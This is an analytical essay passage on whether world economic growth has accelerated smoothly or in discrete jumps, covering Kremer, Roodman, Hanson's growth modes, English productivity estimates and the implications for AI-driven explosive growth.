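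Finally, Garfinkel argued that different things drove growth before and after industrialisation. He recalled reading that much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, and little from better machines. Before industrialisation, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. A waterwheel could power only what stood next to it. Earlier in the exchange, he had listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including education, finance, attitudes to commerce and organised research.

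Christiano thought that a long list of causes weakened Garfinkel's case. He argued that one cause can change suddenly, but seven causes changing at random would average out to gradual acceleration, so Garfinkel had to explain why they all changed at once. Garfinkel replied that one can know that things changed together without knowing why, and that historians often describe a chain reaction in which one change set off the next. He admitted that he had never found these accounts fully satisfying. A chain reaction would be a reasonable answer, but it needs historical evidence, which the length of the list doesn't provide.

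Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, contributed an account that does not fit neatly on either side. He wrote that each improvement gives a limited boost. The tractor, for example, helps the first farms a great deal and later ones less, until every farm has one. What looks like exponential growth is many such boosts overlapping, and when they become less frequent the economy seems to stagnate. Their effect also depends on the size of the sector they reach. A major advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming. Howes also cited the economic historian Gregory Clark's calculations of English wages. Wages did not pass their medieval level until the nineteenth century when measured by what a farm labourer bought, but they had improved steadily since about 1500 when measured by what a middle-class American buys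 today. The date at which growth seems to take off therefore depends partly on what one measures. Howes's account does not explain why improvements became more frequent.

### When English productivity began to grow

England has unusually good records of wages and population, and Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate its productivity from 1250 to 1870. They start from the same crowding effect as Kremer, in which more workers on fixed land earn less. In its simplest form, their equation is

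log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.70 × log population

They took the figure 0.70 from the Black Death, which killed much of the population and raised survivors' wages. They then count any change in wages that population cannot explain as a change in productivity. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose. The population later recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages would have been higher in 1630. Soon afterwards, wages and population began to rise together.

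In their fuller model, which includes capital, productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Growth began well before steam power, so a single jump around 1800 does not fit. But the estimates cannot show that growth rose in steps, because the model assumes steps. It fixes one break at 1810 and estimates the date of another between 1550 and 1800. The estimates also cannot rule out very slow growth before 1600. Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade between 1200 and 1500, which is well within the margin of error.

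Later growth is harder to reconcile with his law. In Kremer's table, world population rises from 350 million in 1400 to 610 million in 1700. If growth had risen in proportion to population, it would have gone from 0.4% a decade to about 0.7%. The English estimate for 1600 to 1800 is 2% a decade, with a range of roughly 1% to 4%. For England, the evidence favours a change of regime, though in stages over two centuries. This evidence is weaker for the world as a whole, where a defender of stable dynamics can treat England's lead as more noise.

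Bouscasse and colleagues also found support for Garfinkel's point about energy. Energy use in England and Wales rose about elevenfold between 1700 and 1850, and nearly all of the increase was coal. Coal needs no fields or forests, so land became less of a constraint. They estimate that 1% more land raised output by 0.54% before industrialisation, but by only 0.29% by 1860. If they hold the effect of land constant, they get productivity growth of 16% a decade after 1800 instead of 5%, so much of what looks like faster invention was the easing of the land constraint.

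In Kremer's model, the population growth that a given rate of invention can support is inversely proportional to this figure. A fall from 0.54 to 0.29 would nearly double that growth, with no more people and no more ideas per person. The term s, which the growth equation treats as constant, would then have changed. Kremer's defenders can reply that the steam engine was itself an invention, and that a larger population made it likely to come sooner. That would explain why the barrier fell, but growth would still have worked differently afterwards.

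## What each reading implies about future growth

Evidence against the hyperbolic curve is not evidence that growth will stay near 3% a year. On the phase-transition reading, the growth rate has jumped at least once, which leaves open whether it could jump again. Roodman described the conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up. This expectation has a long precedent in the United States, where income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. But Roodman knew of no theory that explains steady growth as simply as Kremer's explains acceleration.

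Growth could also fade. In Jones's version of Kremer's model, technology grows at a percentage rate of g × p × A^(φ−1). If population p stops growing and φ is below 1, that rate falls as technology A rises. With φ = 0, for example, doubling the level of technology halves its growth rate. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argued that if there are only so many transformative inventions and people made most of them in the last 200 years, growth will slow toward zero, and the sharp upward bend in the historical curve will turn out to be the middle of an S-curve. Roodman replied that earlier slowdowns had ended in new bursts of innovation, though he granted that this one might be different. The S-curve is hard to test in advance because nobody can count the inventions that remain.

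### Hanson's series of growth modes

An economist at George Mason University, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, worked out what another jump might look like. He revised the paper in 2000, using 54 estimates of world output that go back two million years. He assumed that each era has its own growth mode, with a constant doubling time, and combined an old mode x with a new mode y as follows:

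output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the formula adds the two modes. A larger a makes the switch between them more sudden, and a value near 0 spreads it over a long time. Hanson chose the values that best fitted the data: 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He thought this difference made sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas farming and industry complemented each other.

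| Growth mode | Doubling time | Date it became the larger part | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The doubling time of output fell by a factor of about 246 with the shift to farming and about 144 with the shift to industry. If it falls by a similar factor again, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next growth mode. Hanson calculated that if such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the next six years than it had in the previous two million. He suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology, which would explain why it doesn't start sooner.

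Two transitions are very few to infer a pattern from. Hanson added a third by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, roughly 150 times the doubling time for hunters. But he acknowledged that brain size does not translate directly into output.

The doubling time for industry is also an extrapolation. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he got 6.3 years by assuming that the transition to industry was only half complete. At the 2020 midpoint, his equation puts growth halfway between the rates of the two modes, at about 5.5% a year, but actual growth in 2019 was about 3%. Hanson also fitted a second model, a sum of four exponentials, which describes the past almost as well. It gives the next mode a doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four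 years, so the prediction of two weeks depends heavily on the choice of model.

The timing is even less certain. Hanson's estimates for the next transition range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and on what he assumed the eras have in common. He tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials forecast 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the transition to industry at 2060. However, it gave almost the same doubling time for industry as the full data, and Hanson concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his dates.

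Separate growth modes could still lead to a singularity. Roodman pointed out that if each new mode is over a hundred times faster than the last and adds about as much growth, each will also be over a hundred times shorter. Infinitely many modes would then fit into a finite time, as do the ever-shorter doubling times of hyperbolic growth. Hanson thought it might be reasonable to expect one more mode, but not an infinite series.

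### What the participants expect

Garfinkel thought that people who accept the episodic view should ask how likely growth is to jump at least once more, given that it has already jumped twice. He put the probability above 50%, depending on one's prior, or how likely one thought such jumps were before looking at history. This is lower than the probability from extending the hyperbola, but he still advised that "we should make sure to have our seatbelts buckled".

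He gave no calculation, but Laplace's rule of succession illustrates the idea. If an event has happened on k of n occasions and we know nothing else, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (k+1)/(n+2). The foraging and farming eras both ended in a jump, so the rule gives a 3/4 chance that the industrial era will too. Someone who starts out more doubtful about jumps will get a lower number. Either number is the chance of a jump at any time, even three thousand years from now.

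The estimated probability of another jump in growth this century depends on whether one measures time in years or in doublings of output. A commenter on the essay identified this choice as a root of the disagreement between Garfinkel and Christiano. Roodman's series from 10,000 BCE to 2019 covers about 12,000 years and 15 doublings, with two jumps. That is one jump every 6,000 years, which gives less than a 2% chance of a jump in the next century. Counted in doublings, it is one jump every 7.5, and since output growing at 3% doubles about 4.3 times in a century, the chance is about 43%. Both figures are crude, but they differ only because of the unit chosen, and two past jumps are too few to show which unit is right.

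Christiano measured time in doublings, but he concluded only "maybe, maybe not" about a coming take-off when he extrapolated from history. He still considered this result important, because without it he might have taken very seriously the common assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. It also led him to dismiss the argument that this century can't be unusually important because most centuries aren't. His best guess was that acceleration would eventually resume, and he thought this followed equally from reading history as a series of revolutions. But he thought decades of slow growth had made stagnation more likely than the long-run record suggests. He looked at the technology itself for anything more specific.

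Roodman put significant weight on the possibility that all the accelerations are in the past. Even so, he argued that a small chance of hyperbolic growth should change how people think about extreme outcomes. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the economy grows tenfold by 2100 and a 1% chance that it grows 10,000-fold. Tenfold growth is still the most likely outcome, but the average is about 110-fold, and nearly all of that comes from the 1%. In Roodman's own model the average is infinite, so giving that model any chance of being right makes the overall average infinite too. That result can't be taken literally, since it relies on an infinity that he considered impossible. The argument also works with large finite numbers, but then its force depends on how large and how likely they are, and the historical data provide little evidence about either.

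Roodman's colleague Holden Karnofsky had cited the accelerating curve in a series of blog posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth* (2021), he asked what would happen to his case if the curve were wrong. He still thought the data fitted it reasonably well, though ambiguously. He thought the case for explosive growth would be "some amount weaker" without the curve but would survive, because it rests mainly on economic theory. He also used history to answer people who demand exceptionally strong evidence for any forecast that breaks with constant growth. A series of growth modes answers them nearly as well as a smooth curve, since growth has not been constant in either case. He found Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess, but saw no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern.

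### How past extrapolations have fared

Von Foerster's curve for world population reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. For 2023 it gives around 50 billion, but the World Bank's figure was 8.06 billion. Yet the forecast looked accurate for decades. Yakovenko gives the constant in von Foerster's formula as 180 billion, so the predicted population is 180 billion divided by the number of years left until that date. For mid-2000, with about 26 years left, the formula gives 6.8 billion, only about a tenth too high.

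By then, however, the curve's growth rate was far too high. On a hyperbola with b = 1, the growth rate is 1 divided by the years left before the singularity, which gives 3.8% a year for 2000. Actual growth was below its 1968 peak of 2.1%. A curve can therefore match a population's size for decades after it stops matching its growth rate. The same could be true of gross world product, so a close fit to its past level is weak evidence that growth is still accelerating.

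Yakovenko refitted the hyperbola to population from 1700 to 2000 and got a singularity in 2030. Because population has been below that curve since 2000, he replaced the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion in the same year. His new formula is symmetrical around the peak, so it predicts that population will fall after 2030 as fast as it rose before, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The predicted decline comes from the shape of the formula, not from a study of births and deaths, so it deserves about as much caution as the singularity.

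Growth in economic output has not slowed as much as population growth, and the forecast depends heavily on which of the two is used. Roodman's model put the median date of the singularity at 2047 when he fitted it to output, and at 2175 when he fitted it to population alone. The output forecast has also changed over time. When he ended his preferred series in 2000 as a robustness check, the median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it 16 years later, to 2047, because growth did not speed up as the model implied it should.

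The 2047 date also depends on growth of about 7% in 2019, more than twice the actual rate of about 3%. Starting from 3% moves the singularity to about 2080 and delays explosive growth, which researchers often define as 30% a year. The time left until the singularity is 1 / (b × growth rate). Since that time shortens by one year every year, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by b each year. Growth takes about 20 years to reach 30% from 7%, but about 55 years from 3%, because the earliest increases are the slowest. If recent growth has been unusually low by chance, 55 years is too long. But anyone who uses the model to argue that explosive growth will come by the 2040s is assuming that growth has already accelerated much more than it has.

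The old process may also no longer operate. Kremer's mechanism needs extra output to lead to extra people, which no longer happens in rich countries. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while incomes rose greatly. Roodman's model does not strictly need a growing population, since society can also invest output directly in technology, but in recent decades such investment has not been enough to make growth accelerate. So even if growth was hyperbolic for ten thousand years, extending the curve assumes that something else will do what population growth used to do.

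### Artificial intelligence and the historical argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual candidate because, if machines could do research, an economy could turn output into more researchers by building more machines. Christiano suggested that if an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, it might add at least 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up 10% of output, and about 10 points a year or two later. A fast-growing sector has little effect on overall growth until it is large, as with the spread of industry from Britain.

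Most of the case for such a take-off does not depend on ancient history. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, a report by Tom Davidson, points out that if AI lets capital replace labour, more capital produces more output, which pays for more capital. The report uses history in what it calls an "ignorance perspective". Someone who distrusts every detailed model of growth still knows that growth has sped up greatly in the past, and should therefore assign some probability to it speeding up again. Garfinkel's criticism hardly affects this argument, because he agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. But the argument provides no way to estimate how likely another acceleration is, or when it would come.

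Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also combines history with theory. It relies mainly on models in which AI automates research or replaces labour, and on estimates of how much software improves with further research, but it cites Hanson's paper as evidence that long-run growth points to a possible explosion toward the middle of this century. Hanson's work supports the possibility of another acceleration but gives much less support to the date, since the dates in the May 2000 version of his paper span two centuries and some had already passed when he published it.
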